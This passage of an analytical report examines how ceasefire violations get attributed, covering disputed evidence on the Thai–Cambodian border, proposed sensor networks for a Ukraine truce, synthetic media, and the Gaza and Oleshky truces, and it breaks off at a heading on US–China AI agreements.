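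Which country the mines were in was also less certain than the satellite positioning suggested. A phone can show where a mine lay to within a few metres, but not which country the place belongs to if the two governments use different lines. Two days after the announcement, the Thai foreign ministry explained that temporary markers in another sector showed only the line each side claimed, and that a boundary would exist only once both had agreed to it. The Thai Public Relations Department's *Summary of Press Briefing on Thai-Cambodian Border Situation on 26 November 2025* (2025) contains both that explanation and the claim that every mine was "well within Thai territory".

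Neither the August terms nor the October declaration expressly banned laying mines. Thailand could argue that a new mine was a use of force or a provocation, which the texts did forbid. That reading is reasonable, but the observers had no evident authority to rule on it.

### From the suspension to the December fighting

Thailand suspended the declaration before the observers reported, so their finding did not cause the suspension. Thailand presented the finding as independent proof, Cambodia rejected it, and neither country changed its position.

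By then Thai officers were also casting doubt on observers who visited the Cambodian side. On 19 November Cambodia's defence ministry said ASEAN observers had abandoned a visit in Pursat province after hearing an explosion on the Thai side. The Thai marine commander in the area, Thammanoon Wanna, told the newspaper *Khaosod* that Cambodia had brought a fake observer team to the border and staged the incident. He said he had watched about 30 villagers in blue hats through binoculars and sent up a drone. A Cambodian political geographer argued on Facebook that the explosion was evidence of a Thai violation. Neither government had published an independent investigation when Cambodia Daily's *ASEAN observers halt ceasefire verification in Pursat after weapon blast* appeared. A list of the observers' visits, shared with both armies in advance, would at least have settled who they were.

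Fighting resumed about two weeks after Thailand published the finding. The fighting killed around 50 people and displaced more than a million, according to The Star's *Asean supports immediate ceasefire agreed by Cambodia and Thailand* (2025).

During this open fighting, Thailand announced that it had retaken Ta Kwai temple and a nearby hill. Lieutenant General Boonsin Padklang, a former regional commander, visited the troops there, and Cambodian media posted claims that he had filmed the visit in a studio. The Nation's *Cambodia claims Boonsin’s Ta Kwai, Hill 350 visit was staged* (2025) reports an allegation that the Cambodian posts were AI-generated, but includes no analysis to support it. Each side was accusing the other of fabrication. Boonsin replied that the visit was also on video, but more footage from the same source would be unlikely to persuade anyone who already suspected that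 it was filmed in a studio.

On 25 December a mine injured two Thai soldiers who were clearing the ground around the temple. The Thai foreign ministry's announcement of the injuries was better evidence of Thai control, because a government has little reason to invent a soldier's permanent disability. The ministry's claim that Cambodia laid the mine still needed proof.

The two defence ministers signed a new ceasefire on 27 December. The full text, published in the Thai government's *Thailand and Cambodia Sign Joint Statement Agreeing to Immediate Ceasefire* (2025), filled one gap in the earlier agreements. Both sides reaffirmed their obligations under the Ottawa Convention, so laying an anti-personnel mine now clearly violated the ceasefire document too. They also agreed to strengthen the observers' role in verifying all its measures and to keep their official media teams in regular contact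 to manage disinformation. But the text still did not specify who would decide whether information was false, or what would follow if the observers found a violation.

### The Chong Bok video and the observers in 2026

On 4 June 2026 Thai troops discovered improvised anti-tank mines near Hill 745 at Chong Bok, a disputed area that Cambodia calls Mombey. Thailand protested, and Cambodia replied in a letter that it could not verify who owned the devices, what type they were or when they had been placed, and that its military was not involved. Hours later Thailand released a video. According to Thai Examiner, the Thai military said it showed two Cambodian soldiers carrying the devices and placing them near Thai positions. The military identified the soldiers from their uniforms as members of Cambodia's 21st Infantry Brigade.

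If the video is authentic and recent, it answers more of the five questions than any of the 2025 evidence. It shows the act, and the uniforms suggest which unit was involved. The December agreement forbade troop movements towards the other side's position, so Thailand would not need to prove who owns the hill. Thailand could not rely on the Ottawa clause here, because the convention covers only anti-personnel mines.

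The case therefore rests heavily on the recording. Uniforms are easy to copy, and Thailand had already been accused of dressing people up as Cambodian soldiers. The original file, with the camera's position and the date, would be much stronger evidence than the published clip. There is no sign that Thailand gave the file to the observers or that an independent party examined it. Cambodia's letter came before the video, so it was not a denial of the footage, and Thai Examiner does not report a later Cambodian claim that the video was staged or AI-generated.

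The Philippines took over leadership of the observer team from Malaysia in March. Beltran (2026) reports in *Asean monitors* that the observers toured both sides again in late June. Thai officials briefed 13 of them in Sisaket on alleged landmine use and rocket fire, and Cambodian officials showed observers a damaged temple. Beltran does not list Chong Bok among the stops. Analysts told Beltran that monitors without enforcement powers risk merely validating each side's propaganda.

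The hosts' announcements give some support to that criticism. When observers visited O'Smach in August 2026, Cambodia's state news agency, AKP, headlined its report *ASEAN Observer Team Inspects Unlawful Thai Military Positions in Oddar Meanchey Province* (2026). The observers may have thought the positions unlawful, but AKP took the story from the defence ministry's press release. Thailand had presented the observers' work in much the same way the previous November.

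By then, many of the complaints concerned things that could be proved without video. Cambodia objected to Thai shipping containers, barbed wire and trenches on land it claims. The December agreement bars fortifications "beyond their own side" and requires troops to stay where they are, but it also provides that its arrangements do not affect the boundary. In late August a Thai general said troops should remain in the agreed positions. Cambodia's information minister answered, in AKP's *Information Minister* (2026), that a ceasefire document could not be used to redraw the border.

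On 7 October the Cambodian Liaison Group took observers to An Ses, where the defence ministry says Thai positions prevent 1,114 civilians from returning home. A week later, with the ceasefire still in force, the mission's head, Commodore Glenn Dizon of the Philippines, met a Cambodian regional commander, who briefed the team on the border and promised full support for its work.

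## Could sensors reduce the dependence on video in a future Ukraine ceasefire?

On the Thai–Cambodian border, the armies largely decided what observers saw, and much of the disputed evidence came from one side's phones and cameras. Several proposals for Ukraine would give monitors their own sensors, including microphones, seismometers, radars and drones. These could record many violations without anyone filming them.

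These plans have not been put into practice, and in early December 2026 no general ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine was in force. Xinhua's *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end* (2026) reports that negotiators made no progress on one in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, and that the Kremlin had no plans for another round that year. Knowledge of the sensors comes partly from the monitored ceasefire in the Donbas and partly from the open warfare since 2022.

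### The proposals

The Coalition of the Willing is a group of mostly European states that support Ukraine. After meeting Ukrainian and American representatives on 6 January, its members said in the *Paris Declaration* (2026) that they were ready to join a proposed US-led mechanism to monitor and verify a ceasefire once it took effect. A special commission would "address any breaches, attribute responsibility, and determine remedies", a much broader mandate than the OSCE mission's. The declaration does not specify which sensors the mechanism would use or whether Russia would sit on the commission. In December, European governments were also preparing a format for talks with Russia that included a working group on ceasefire monitoring, according to Nowakowsky (2026), in *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism*.

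*Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND (Charap, Haberman and colleagues, 2025), puts the line separating the two militaries at about 3,300 kilometres. The front makes up 1,100 kilometres of it, and most of the rest is Ukraine's border with Russia and Belarus. At the staffing levels of past peacekeeping missions, monitoring the whole line would take roughly 330,000 people. The paper includes this figure only to show that human monitors could not do the job alone.

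The plan varies with the terrain. Tethered balloons with cameras would watch the northern forests, where ground sensors see little. Long-range drones and radars would cover the open eastern steppe, and buoys with cameras would mark and watch the Dnipro River.

Kemp, writing for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, plans for a front of more than 1,000 kilometres with a buffer zone 15 kilometres wide. The scheme combines layers of monitoring on land, in the air and at sea, including satellites, balloons, ground sensors, coastal radars and patrol boats. Grand-Clément also recommends using layers that compensate for one another's failures. Cloud may block a satellite camera, for example, but it does not stop a seismometer.

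Some of these sensors would replace video. Kemp suggests surrounding stores of withdrawn weapons with sensors that detect any movement in or out. An ordinary fibre-optic cable could do this if a device at one end measures how vibrations along the cable disturb the light inside it. This technique can detect vehicles and even footsteps, although it is still new. If a howitzer left its store, the mission would have a record of the time and place without a picture.

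### Locating a gun by sound

Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if two microphones record the same shot two seconds apart, the gun was about 680 metres nearer to the first. The places that fit this description form a curve, one branch of a hyperbola. A third microphone gives a second time difference and therefore a second curve, and the gun was where the two curves cross. If they cross twice, a fourth microphone is needed to tell which point is right. The calculation uses only the differences between arrival times, so it doesn't require knowing when the gun fired.

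The accuracy of the calculated position depends on where the microphones are. Suppose a mission places three in a row, two kilometres apart, and a gun fires 10 kilometres straight ahead of the middle one. The sound travels 198 metres farther to each outer microphone and arrives 0.58 seconds later. At 11 kilometres, the delay would be 0.53 seconds. An error of 0.05 seconds, from a gust of wind or a faulty clock, can shift the calculated position by about a kilometre towards or away from the microphones. The same error in the measured delay between the two outer microphones shifts it only about 40 metres sideways.

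A row of microphones measures a gun's direction well but its distance poorly, and the distance may decide whose side of the line the gun was on. Microphones on both sides would locate it much better. A wide buffer zone would also help, because an error of one kilometre matters little if the armies are 15 kilometres apart. The calculation has to account for temperature, because a two-second difference in arrival time means about 650 metres at −10°C and 686 metres at 20°C.

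The OSCE mission tried acoustic sensors in the Donbas, with limited success, and stopped using them in 2020. The sensors could locate a single shot, but heavy fire overwhelmed them. When ten guns fire within a few seconds, it is hard to match a bang at one microphone with the same bang at another. Echoes from buildings make this harder. Microphones would work better in a quieter ceasefire, where fakes could do the most harm.

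Counter-battery radar works better under heavy fire. It tracks shells in flight and traces their paths back to the guns. The OSCE mission decided against using it because soldiers might have mistaken its signal for an enemy radar's and fired on the crew. Charap and colleagues would put the radars on tethered balloons, where nobody would be at risk.

### What seismic and infrasound networks add

An explosion also sends waves through the ground and produces infrasound, sound too low for people to hear. Both can travel hundreds of kilometres. Ground waves move at up to about eight kilometres a second, so they could cover 100 kilometres in about 13 seconds, while infrasound would take almost five minutes. A site that records both can use the gap between their arrival times to estimate how far away the explosion was.

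The best evidence for using these signals in a war comes from NORSAR, a Norwegian research institute. *Widening the ceasefire toolkit* (Dando, Egeland and Schutte, 2025) describes how NORSAR researchers used an array of 24 seismometers at Malyn, about 100 kilometres north-west of Kyiv, that normally monitors for nuclear tests. Software tests possible source locations in turn. For each one, it shifts every seismometer's recording by the time a wave would take to arrive from there, then adds the recordings together. The signals reinforce each other only near the true source.

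Between 24 February and 3 November 2022, the system located 1,282 explosions in an area of about 300 by 220 kilometres. The results closely matched a public map of reported attacks and included many attacks that the media had missed. In about 30 per cent of cases, the recordings also contained infrasound, which let the researchers narrow the location further.

These results come from open warfare, and several limits would matter more in a ceasefire. Dando and colleagues call the locations precise but give no error in kilometres, so it is unclear whether the system could place a blast inside or outside a buffer zone. Size estimates were imprecise. For the largest blast the researchers could tie to an attack, a missile strike on Chernihiv, the lower estimate fitted a 700-kilogram warhead, but the upper one exceeded any known Russian conventional weapon. Existing stations generally miss hand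 grenades and light mortars, and seismic monitoring does not detect rifle fire. Coverage is poorer in the south and east, where most of the front lies, than in the north-west.

More seismic and infrasound stations would help, and they are cheap by military standards. A high-quality seismic instrument costs about $20,000 and an infrasound instrument about $10,000. Dando and colleagues think a network could be ready within months. Some of the infrastructure already exists. Pásztor (2025), in *Bulletin of the Central and Eastern European Infrasound Network 2023-2024*, describes a regional network of ten infrasound arrays, which Ukraine joined in 2019.

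Explosions that are not attacks would be a persistent problem for sensors. The NORSAR team had to separate attacks from quarry blasts and screened its automated results by hand. By one United Nations estimate, mines and unexploded munitions may contaminate 23 per cent of Ukraine's land, so engineers will be setting off explosions there for years. A mission would need both armies to announce planned detonations in advance, and an unannounced blast would then warrant a patrol.

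Seismic evidence is most useful when a party denies that anything exploded. It helped to show that explosives, not poor maintenance, almost certainly destroyed the Kakhovka Dam in June 2023, and that explosions caused the Nord Stream pipeline leaks in 2022. It could not identify the culprit in either case. At long range, it mainly shows where a shell or missile landed, and an attack drone has no gun to locate. Even a perfect record of the blast may therefore reveal little about who launched the weapon.

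### Why several records are harder to forge than one

Faking an explosion on video takes one convincing file, but faking it across a sensor network would also require inserting a matching signal into each station's records at the right moment. At 340 metres a second, infrasound from a single blast would reach stations 50, 120 and 200 kilometres away after roughly two and a half, six and ten minutes. The archives may also belong to institutes in different countries, in which case bribing or hacking one operator would not be enough.

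A party could set off a real explosion and blame the other side, a false-flag risk that Dando and colleagues acknowledge. Every sensor would correctly record the blast, but the accusation would be false. A forger could also wait for a real explosion and attach a synthetic clip to it, much as someone did with the strike on Evin prison. The sensors would confirm the time and place of the explosion, but not what the clip showed.

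Each kind of sensor also has its own weaknesses.

| Sensor | What it can add to a video | How it can fail or mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Microphones near the front | The position of a gun | Heavy fire, echoes, faulty clocks, sabotage |
| Seismometers | The time and place of a blast | Small weapons go unrecorded; quarrying and demining look like attacks |
| Infrasound sensors | A second record of the blast | Wind and weather |
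| Counter-battery radar | The path of a shell back to its gun | Jamming; soldiers may mistake it for the enemy's |
| Satellites | Heavy weapons in a closed zone | Cloud, and gaps between images |
| Drones | A close view of a site | Jamming, gunfire, bad weather |

Some of these weaknesses are easy to exploit. In the Donbas, observers suspected the parties of timing certain activities for when the mission's satellites were not overhead. That is harder now that there are more commercial satellites. Microphones that set their clocks by satellite navigation signals could be vulnerable to false signals, because a small clock error can shift a gun's estimated position by a kilometre.

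Seismometers are harder to attack because a mission can bury them far from the front. Dando and colleagues add that each army would want the stations on its own territory to keep working, because those are best placed to detect attacks on it. This argument is persuasive for detecting incoming shells but less so for the microphones that would locate the gun. The best-placed microphones would be on the side that fired, and an army planning to fire would have a reason to switch them off.

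Sensor data can also lose its independence after it is recorded. If every sensor reports to a single database, someone who can alter that database can alter all the evidence at once. The sensors' owners would need to keep their original recordings so that anyone could compare them with the mission's copy.

### Drones that identify themselves

Monitors' drones pose a special problem because soldiers cannot easily tell them from drones about to attack. The OSCE mission lost many drones to gunfire and jamming, and both armies are now much better at bringing them down. Kemp wants to restrict military drones in the buffer zone, for example by banning them from flying below 3,000 metres, and to give the monitors' drones an electronic identity.

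Under this scheme, which Kemp takes from the analyst Benjamin Cook, every authorised drone would broadcast a signed, rapidly changing code. A ledger shared by both armies and any agreed third party would list the valid signatures, so a receiver could check a code at once. A drone without a valid code would trigger an alarm. Because the code keeps changing, an enemy could not record it and replay it later.

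The code shows only whether a drone belongs to the mission. If an unidentified drone drops a grenade, the alarm does not show which army sent it. Jamming could also drown out an authorised drone's code and make it look like an intruder. Kemp would reserve a few radio channels for monitors and place receivers along the zone to detect unauthorised signals. But drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable need no radio link and are immune to jamming. Soldiers would also have to trust the code enough to hold their fire.

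Charap and colleagues also propose simpler precautions. The mission would notify both armies before flying its larger drones, and the agreement would define jamming as a violation. An army that jammed an announced flight could not plausibly claim to have mistaken it for an attack.

### One data centre for two armies

These devices would produce far more data than a small staff could monitor. Charap and colleagues recommend a fusion centre, where software would combine the data streams, look for anomalies and alert a person. A seismic signal could prompt the centre to send up a drone while any smoke was still visible. Kemp would let both armies add and consult information on equal terms, with third parties helping to analyse it, perhaps in another country.

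The Black Sea Grain Initiative of 2022 is a modest precedent from the war itself. Russia and Ukraine sent representatives to a joint centre that registered and monitored merchant ships, until the arrangement collapsed in July 2023. Both countries had an economic interest in it, and a list of grain ships reveals much less than live pictures of an army's positions.

A ceasefire centre would therefore have to decide how much data to share. A catalogue of explosions, with times, places and estimated sizes, would let both armies check an accusation while revealing little else. Raw drone footage would be better evidence for some violations, but it would show where trenches and air defences are. The plans do not settle this trade-off.

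AI could reduce the staff needed to sort the data, but Charap and colleagues warn that it will raise false alarms and miss real events, especially if someone is trying to deceive it. Too many false alarms lead staff to ignore the system or raise its threshold, and so miss more real violations. An army could exploit this by causing harmless alarms every night before a serious violation. Charap and colleagues suggest that monitors stage mock violations to see how many the system catches. These tests would also give the mission an error rate to show a sceptical commander.

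### Consent, ownership and the suspicion of spying

A good sensor network would make it much harder for a party to deny that a heavy shell had landed, or to pass off an explosion from February as one from March. But the parties would still need to accept the equipment, its owners and its findings.

Charap and colleagues expect the armies, which already have many of the same sensors, to keep them after a ceasefire. They argue that a mission's equipment is meant "to provide the referee with better binoculars", giving a third party information that does not come from either side. If the armies do keep their sensors, the two commands may often know who fired before the mission does, and the remaining dispute would be over what the mission can establish and say publicly. Verjee and Sticher want a new mission to have explicit authority to name violators, because they think ambiguity would encourage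 cheating.

Sensor ownership is particularly difficult under the Paris plan because the United States would lead the monitoring, and states that arm Ukraine would contribute to it and sit on the commission that assigns blame. Accurate measurements would not make the sensors neutral. OSW (2026), a Warsaw research centre, judged that Russia was likely to reject the Paris arrangements in their existing form. United24 Media's *EU eyes satellite surveillance system for future Ukraine ceasefire monitoring* quotes the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, as saying that a stronger EU Satellite Centre could support monitoring, and that European satellites could also track the tankers Russia uses to evade sanctions. Russia could reasonably object to a supplier of ceasefire images that also tracks its tankers.

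Ukraine would have its own reasons for caution, since a Russian officer with full access to the data centre might learn where Ukrainian units were weak. After years of attacks, civilians may also fear any drone, whoever owns it. Kemp wants the parties to agree on which equipment the mission may use, who receives the data and how to store it.

Kemp also proposes that a side that refuses either advanced sensors or human monitors should accept more of the other. This would make it harder for a side to reject both and still claim to want a working ceasefire, though it could not force a side to accept either. Kemp suggests starting with a local truce, for example around a nuclear power station, where the area is small and both governments have a strong reason to avoid an accident.

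## Is doubt about evidence the main obstacle to attribution?

Better sensors will help attribution only if it usually fails because people cannot agree on what happened. Some writers think synthetic media are causing such disagreement by destroying the record that the parties and outsiders used to share. Others think attribution mostly fails because monitors are not allowed to name a culprit or cannot reach the site, the agreement is vague, or the guarantor governments will not act. They see these problems as older than synthetic media and think fakery makes them only slightly worse. Negotiators with limited time have to decide whether to spend it on authenticating evidence or on mandates, access and penalties.

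### The case that fakes destroy the shared record

The Cipher Brief's *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine*, an opinion essay on the 2026 war in Iran, makes this argument boldly. It argues that Iran spreads AI-generated material mainly to achieve "the destruction of the shared evidentiary foundation that makes accountability possible at all", rather than to make people believe particular falsehoods. Once people conclude that nothing can be known, a government no longer has to win the argument about any one attack.

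Cyabra, a firm that analyses social media, counted more than 145 million views of Iranian-linked disinformation in under two weeks. The European Digital Media Observatory judged the June 2025 war to be the first major conflict in which generative AI produced more misinformation than older methods. But neither finding shows that anyone stopped believing authentic footage.

The essay's better evidence concerns what the journalist Craig Silverman calls "forensic cosplay", in which people invent technical-looking analyses to discredit authentic pictures. Someone published heatmaps supposedly proving that press photographs of a strike site in eastern Tehran were AI-generated. Forensic experts found the heatmaps incoherent, but the posts had drawn hundreds of thousands of views before corrections appeared. A fake research institute published an "error level analysis" of a *New York Times* photograph.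 This technique recompresses a picture and looks for areas that respond differently. The institute had used a screenshot of an Instagram post instead of the original file, which made the result meaningless, but it drew more than 600,000 views on X.

In a joint commission, backing a denial with a forensic report could do more damage than a fake video. A bare denial gives the commission nothing to examine, but someone has to answer a ten-page report with diagrams. If the commission has no forensic expert of its own, each side's officers can rely on their own expert. A commission that decides by consensus would then probably postpone its finding, and that delay may be enough for the accused army.

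The argument has two weaknesses. All of its evidence comes from open warfare, and its best example does not fit the strategy it attributes to Iran. Photographs of a bombed site in Tehran supported Iran's case against its attackers, so discrediting them did not help Iran. Doubt may still spread without anyone planning it.

### The case that monitors lack authority, access and backing

The OSCE mission in eastern Ukraine recorded more than 1.4 million violations between 2015 and 2019, and there is little sign that either side called its imagery fake. The mission still named no violators, because the OSCE read its mandate as forbidding that. This case is stronger evidence than the Iranian material because it comes from a monitored ceasefire.

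Sticher and Verjee's *Do Eyes in the Sky Ensure Peace on the Ground?* examines the same mission and sets out three ways remote sensing could help compliance.

- It can change the parties' incentives, because a party that expects monitors to see a violation may decide against it.
- It can let a party signal good intent by accepting the sensors and leaving them alone.
- It can prevent accidental escalation by giving commanders reliable information about an incident before they retaliate.

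Sticher and Verjee found that remote sensing greatly expanded what the mission could see but had little effect on the parties' behaviour. Their three mechanisms help to explain why. Being seen changes a commander's incentives only if somebody identifies and penalises the violator. Soldiers on both sides were shooting at the drones, so the parties were not signalling good intent either. Doubt about evidence matters most for the third mechanism, preventing retaliation, because a commander has to believe the record quickly.

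A party may also break a ceasefire to see how others will react. Verjee calls this checking for audience costs, meaning the political damage a party suffers when others learn of its conduct. If nobody reacts, the party learns that violations do it little political harm, even if everyone accepts the evidence. Verjee and Sticher add that criticism from a violator's own supporters would probably have had the most influence in Ukraine, but was rare.

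Several policy institutes draw a similar lesson. Smith, Lutsevych and colleagues (2026), in *How a Russia–Ukraine ceasefire could imperil Ukrainian and European security*, write that there was no credible mechanism to punish violations between 2014 and 2022. GPPi (2025), a Berlin think tank, says monitoring cannot work without political commitment and wants it backed by either a strong military presence or sanctions. CSIS's *What Would a Ceasefire in Ukraine Look Like?* concludes from the failure of the Minsk agreements that "vague buffer zones and unarmed monitors do not stop hostilities". When President Zelensky suggested that American satellites and drones could monitor a truce, NUPI's *What would it take for a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine* objected that the idea seemed to lack any mechanism for investigating alleged breaches.

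The weakness of this argument is that its main example is a mission that ended in early 2022 and did not name violators. A mission that named them might have faced many more claims that its evidence was fake.

### Gaza: one side's tally

Gaza has been under an American-brokered ceasefire since 10 October 2025, with little or no independent attribution of violations. The Gaza Government Media Office, part of the Hamas-run administration, publishes a running count of Israeli breaches. Alray's *الإعلامي الحكومي: الاحتلال ارتكب 5,989 خرقاً لاتفاق وقف إطلاق النار بغزة* (2026) reports 5,989 by 2 November 2026, including 753 in October. Three weeks later, Safa's *الإعلامي الحكومي: 6,405 خروقات إسرائيلية خلال 410 أيام من وقف إطلاق النار* (2026) put the total at 6,405 and described the breaches as "field and humanitarian".

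Earlier reports described the count differently. Gulf Times' *Gaza Government Media Office Confirms Documentation of Over 4,000 Israeli Ceasefire Breaches* (2026) refers to attacks by land, air and sea and assaults on residential areas. The Indian newspaper *Madhyamam* (2026) reported that Palestinian officials had formally given the international mediators documents listing more than 3,300 violations.

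| Date of report (2026) | Day of the truce | Israeli breaches alleged | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June | 251 | More than 3,300 | Attacks that violated the agreement |
| 5 August | About 300 | More than 4,000 | Land, air and sea attacks, assaults on residential areas |
| 2 November | 389 | 5,989 | Breaches |
| 24 November | 410 | 6,405 | "Field and humanitarian" breaches |
| 26 November | 413 | 6,464 | "Field events" |

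The count grew by about 13 a day until mid-June and by about 19 a day from then until early November. In October it grew by 24 a day, roughly 55 per cent above the average for the whole truce. But the health ministry's figure of 143 deaths that month is only about 11 per cent above the average implied by the 1,711 deaths in Alray's daily report of 26 November. Israeli forces may have carried out more small attacks, or the office may have begun to count more kinds of act. Each breach adds one to the total, whether it is an airstrike or a "humanitarian" breach, which presumably includes such things as blocked aid.

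The parties' tallies cannot be compared, because Israel does not seem to have published a running count of violations by Hamas. No monitoring body appears to have published a count or a finding on who broke the truce. Outsiders therefore cannot check which incidents appear on both sides' lists.

Authenticity seems to have played little part in the dispute, which is mostly about whether the strikes that Israel announces are justified. In June, *Israeli fire kills four in Gaza, mediators hold more ceasefire talks* (al-Mughrabi, 2026) cited health officials in reporting deaths from Israeli strikes and gunfire while mediators prepared for more talks in Cairo. Around the same time, the mediators received the Palestinian documents, which contained detailed allegations, but no public ruling on them seems to have followed.

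In *The Ceaseless Ceasefire*, Southey (2026) argues that the agreement deserves as much scrutiny as the violations. Its terms make Israeli withdrawal and Palestinian self-government depend largely on decisions by outside powers, with no enforceable end. If Southey is right, even a perfect record of every strike would not address the main grievance.

A list compiled by one party is not a shared record, and outsiders who distrust Hamas will ignore it. But generative AI did not cause this problem. No body that both sides trust seems to have compiled a public record.

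### Oleshky: a truce that nobody said was broken

Oleshky is a Russian-held city across the Dnipro from Kherson. The roughly 2,000 people still there had run out of food, clean water and medicine. Melania Trump, the American first lady, brokered a local ceasefire so that aid could enter and people could leave. It lasted from 3 a.m. on 27 October to 11 p.m. on 1 November 2026, according to *Russia exploits ceasefire to mask military movements, General Staff says* (Rushton, 2026). Open warfare continued elsewhere, and there seems to have been no monitoring mission.

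Accusations began before the truce. Reuters' *Russia Accuses Ukraine of Launching Strikes Against Oleshky Ahead of Ceasefire* (2026) describes a Russian claim that Ukrainian artillery and drones had repeatedly hit the city and blocked food deliveries. Both sides praised the truce once it was in force, and Ukraine confirmed in UNITED24 Media's *30 Hours Without a Single Incident* that the first day had passed quietly. On 30 October, however, Heins (2026) reported in *Oleshky evacuation begins but volunteer claims Russia already moved people* a volunteer's allegation that Russia had already moved residents outside the agreed terms. Close to 800 people eventually left.

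Hours after the truce expired, Ukraine's General Staff said that Russia had used it to rotate troops, strengthen positions, put up more anti-drone defences along roads and bring in ammunition. *Newsweek* could not verify this (Cook, 2026, *Ukraine says Russia used Melania Trump ceasefire to strengthen positions*). Sky News showed Ukrainian drone footage of Russian forces using heavy armoured and logistics vehicles. Russia's human rights commissioner, Yana Lantratova, said there had been "no incidents or violations" (The Moscow Times, 2026, *Oleshky Ceasefire and Aid Operation End Without Any Violations, Lantratova Says*). The Kremlin said it assumed that Ukrainian troops had also used the pause to regroup.

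Nobody appears to have called the footage fake. The Kremlin's remark sounds more like a claim that both armies did the same thing than a denial. Even Ukraine reported no violations while the truce lasted, and its later complaint was that Russia had exploited the ceasefire. Public accounts describe a "regime of silence", which bans firing, but do not specify whether the terms also banned moving troops or ammunition. If they did not, the footage may be authentic and still show no violation. The accounts also do not specify whether the terms banned drone flights, and Ukraine would have been flying drones over Russian positions during the truce to film them.

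Oleshky is only a small test. Both governments wanted the evacuation to succeed, so they had reason to overlook minor incidents for six days. It still shows that parties may choose not to allege violations when an accusation would jeopardize something they want.

### What a 72-hour deadline does to doubt

The guarantors' response would matter more in a general ceasefire in Ukraine. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Ukrainian, European and American officials had discussed a plan for responding to Russian violations in phases. Fornusek (2026) summarises the plan in *West agrees to respond militarily to Russia's ceasefire violations in Ukraine*.

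1. Any Russian breach would bring a diplomatic warning and a response by Ukraine's own army within 24 hours.
2. If violations continued, the Coalition of the Willing would deploy forces.
3. A more extensive Russian attack would bring a Western response backed by the US military, starting 72 hours after the first breach.

Polskie Radio's *U.S., Europe and Ukraine agree on plan to enforce future ceasefire* (2026) divides the phases differently. In its account, Ukrainian forces act only if the warning fails, and the coalition and the United States step in together, possibly within 72 hours. Neither account says who would decide whether a breach had occurred. Under the Paris Declaration, a special commission would attribute responsibility, but it might well take longer than three days.

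A deadline like this makes a short period of doubt useful to the accused army. Suppose a guarantor government wants to be 90 per cent sure of a violation before it sends forces. In the earlier illustration with even starting odds, a video alone met that standard when fakes were rare, but an independent second record was also needed when they were common. The accused army therefore benefits from anything that delays a second record past the third day, such as turning back a patrol, jamming a drone or contesting a sensor's log. It does not have to convince anyone that the video is fake. A government reluctant to fight Russia may welcome a reason to wait.

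How much the army gains depends on when the clock starts.

- If it starts with the breach itself, a dispute uses up the time that governments have for deciding, and they may reach the deadline unsure.
- If it starts with an official finding, each day of argument postpones the response by a day.
- If a pause in the fighting resets it, the army can stop shortly before the deadline and start again later.

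Doubt about evidence probably matters least in the phase that involves American forces. According to Fornusek, that phase requires an extensive attack, and satellites and other sensors would detect large columns of troops without a villager's video. The dispute would more likely be over who started the attack. Smith and colleagues describe a precedent from open warfare, in which Russia accused Ukraine of attacking President Putin's residence and Ukraine denied it. The accusation at first angered the American administration, which later confirmed that no attack had taken place. The news reports they cite on the accusation and on President Trump's rebuttal are dated 30 December 2025 and 5 January 2026, six days apart. A false accusation that stood for that long during a ceasefire would outlast the whole 72-hour schedule.

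This example partly supports both explanations. The facts really were in dispute, but the delay depended on a guarantor willing to take the accusation seriously.

The 24-hour phase has the opposite problem. Fact-checkers have often needed a day or two to expose a wartime fake, so a convincing video of a Russian attack could draw Ukrainian fire before anyone had checked it. GPPi suggests sanctions that return automatically, which would reduce the reward for stalling because guarantors would no longer need to make a new decision each time. But this would also increase the reward for forgery, since a successful fake would trigger a penalty that was hard to stop. Negotiators could limit both risks by allowing automatic penalties only if the accused side had refused inspectors.

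### How to tell which explanation is right

The two explanations make different predictions, and a monitoring mission could test them by recording the step at which each attempt at attribution failed.

| Step | Attribution fails here if | Example from a truce |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | No independent body examines the site or the original file | The Chong Bok video, 2026 |
| Authenticity | Nobody can settle whether the record is genuine | The phone from Phu Makua, 2025 |
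| Facts | The date, place or culprit remains unknown | The mine of 10 November 2025, which nobody could date |
| Terms | The agreement does not say whether the act is a violation | Russian troop movements at Oleshky, 2026 |
| Mandate | Investigators know the culprit but may not say so | The OSCE mission in the Donbas |

A mission can also attribute a violation successfully, only for the finding to have no effect because no guarantor acts on it. The mission should record that separately, as a failure of enforcement.

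Doubt about authenticity was the main reason attribution failed in only a few of the known truce disputes. The clearest example is the dispute over the phone, where the accusation was staging, not AI generation. The known disputes are only those that reached newspapers or researchers.

Many allegations would fail at several steps, so counting only the first failure would be misleading. Suppose a mission can settle authenticity in 80 per cent of 100 allegations, but only 5 per cent would get past all the other steps, because the mission lacks access and is seldom allowed to name anyone. If these obstacles are independent, the mission attributes 100 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 4 violations. Settling every dispute over authenticity would raise that to only 5.

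Now suppose the parties agree on a better mandate and full access, so that half of all allegations would get past the other steps. The mission would then attribute 40 violations, and perfect authentication would add another 10. An accused army would also have more to lose and might dispute more recordings. If those disputes cut the share the mission could authenticate to 60 per cent, the mission would attribute 30 violations. Fakery could therefore be a serious obstacle for a strong mission even if it is a minor one for a weak mission.

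Comparing cases over time would also help. If fakes are destroying the shared record of events, disputes over authenticity should account for a growing share of failed attributions since mid-2025, even in truces where the monitors' mandate and access have not changed. If authority and access matter more, a mission that can go anywhere and name violators should identify most culprits even when fakes are common.

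Missions and joint commissions may already have the necessary material, because they receive allegations and follow them up. Publishing the case files could drive an accused party out of the process, but a mission could publish the number of failures at each step without naming either side.

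## What could verifiers of an agreement on AI learn from ceasefires?

Rival states have not yet agreed to limit how they develop AI, so nobody has accused a government of breaking such an agreement or forged evidence that it did. Knowledge about how to verify an agreement comes from proposals and a few pilot tests. The ceasefire experience that could help comes mainly from monitored ceasefires, in the Donbas and on the Thai–Cambodian border, and partly from open warfare. Studies of AI verification mostly draw precedents from nuclear arms control, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) does. A parallel with ceasefires is therefore an inference unless one of these studies independently reaches the same conclusion.

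### What the United States and China have agreed

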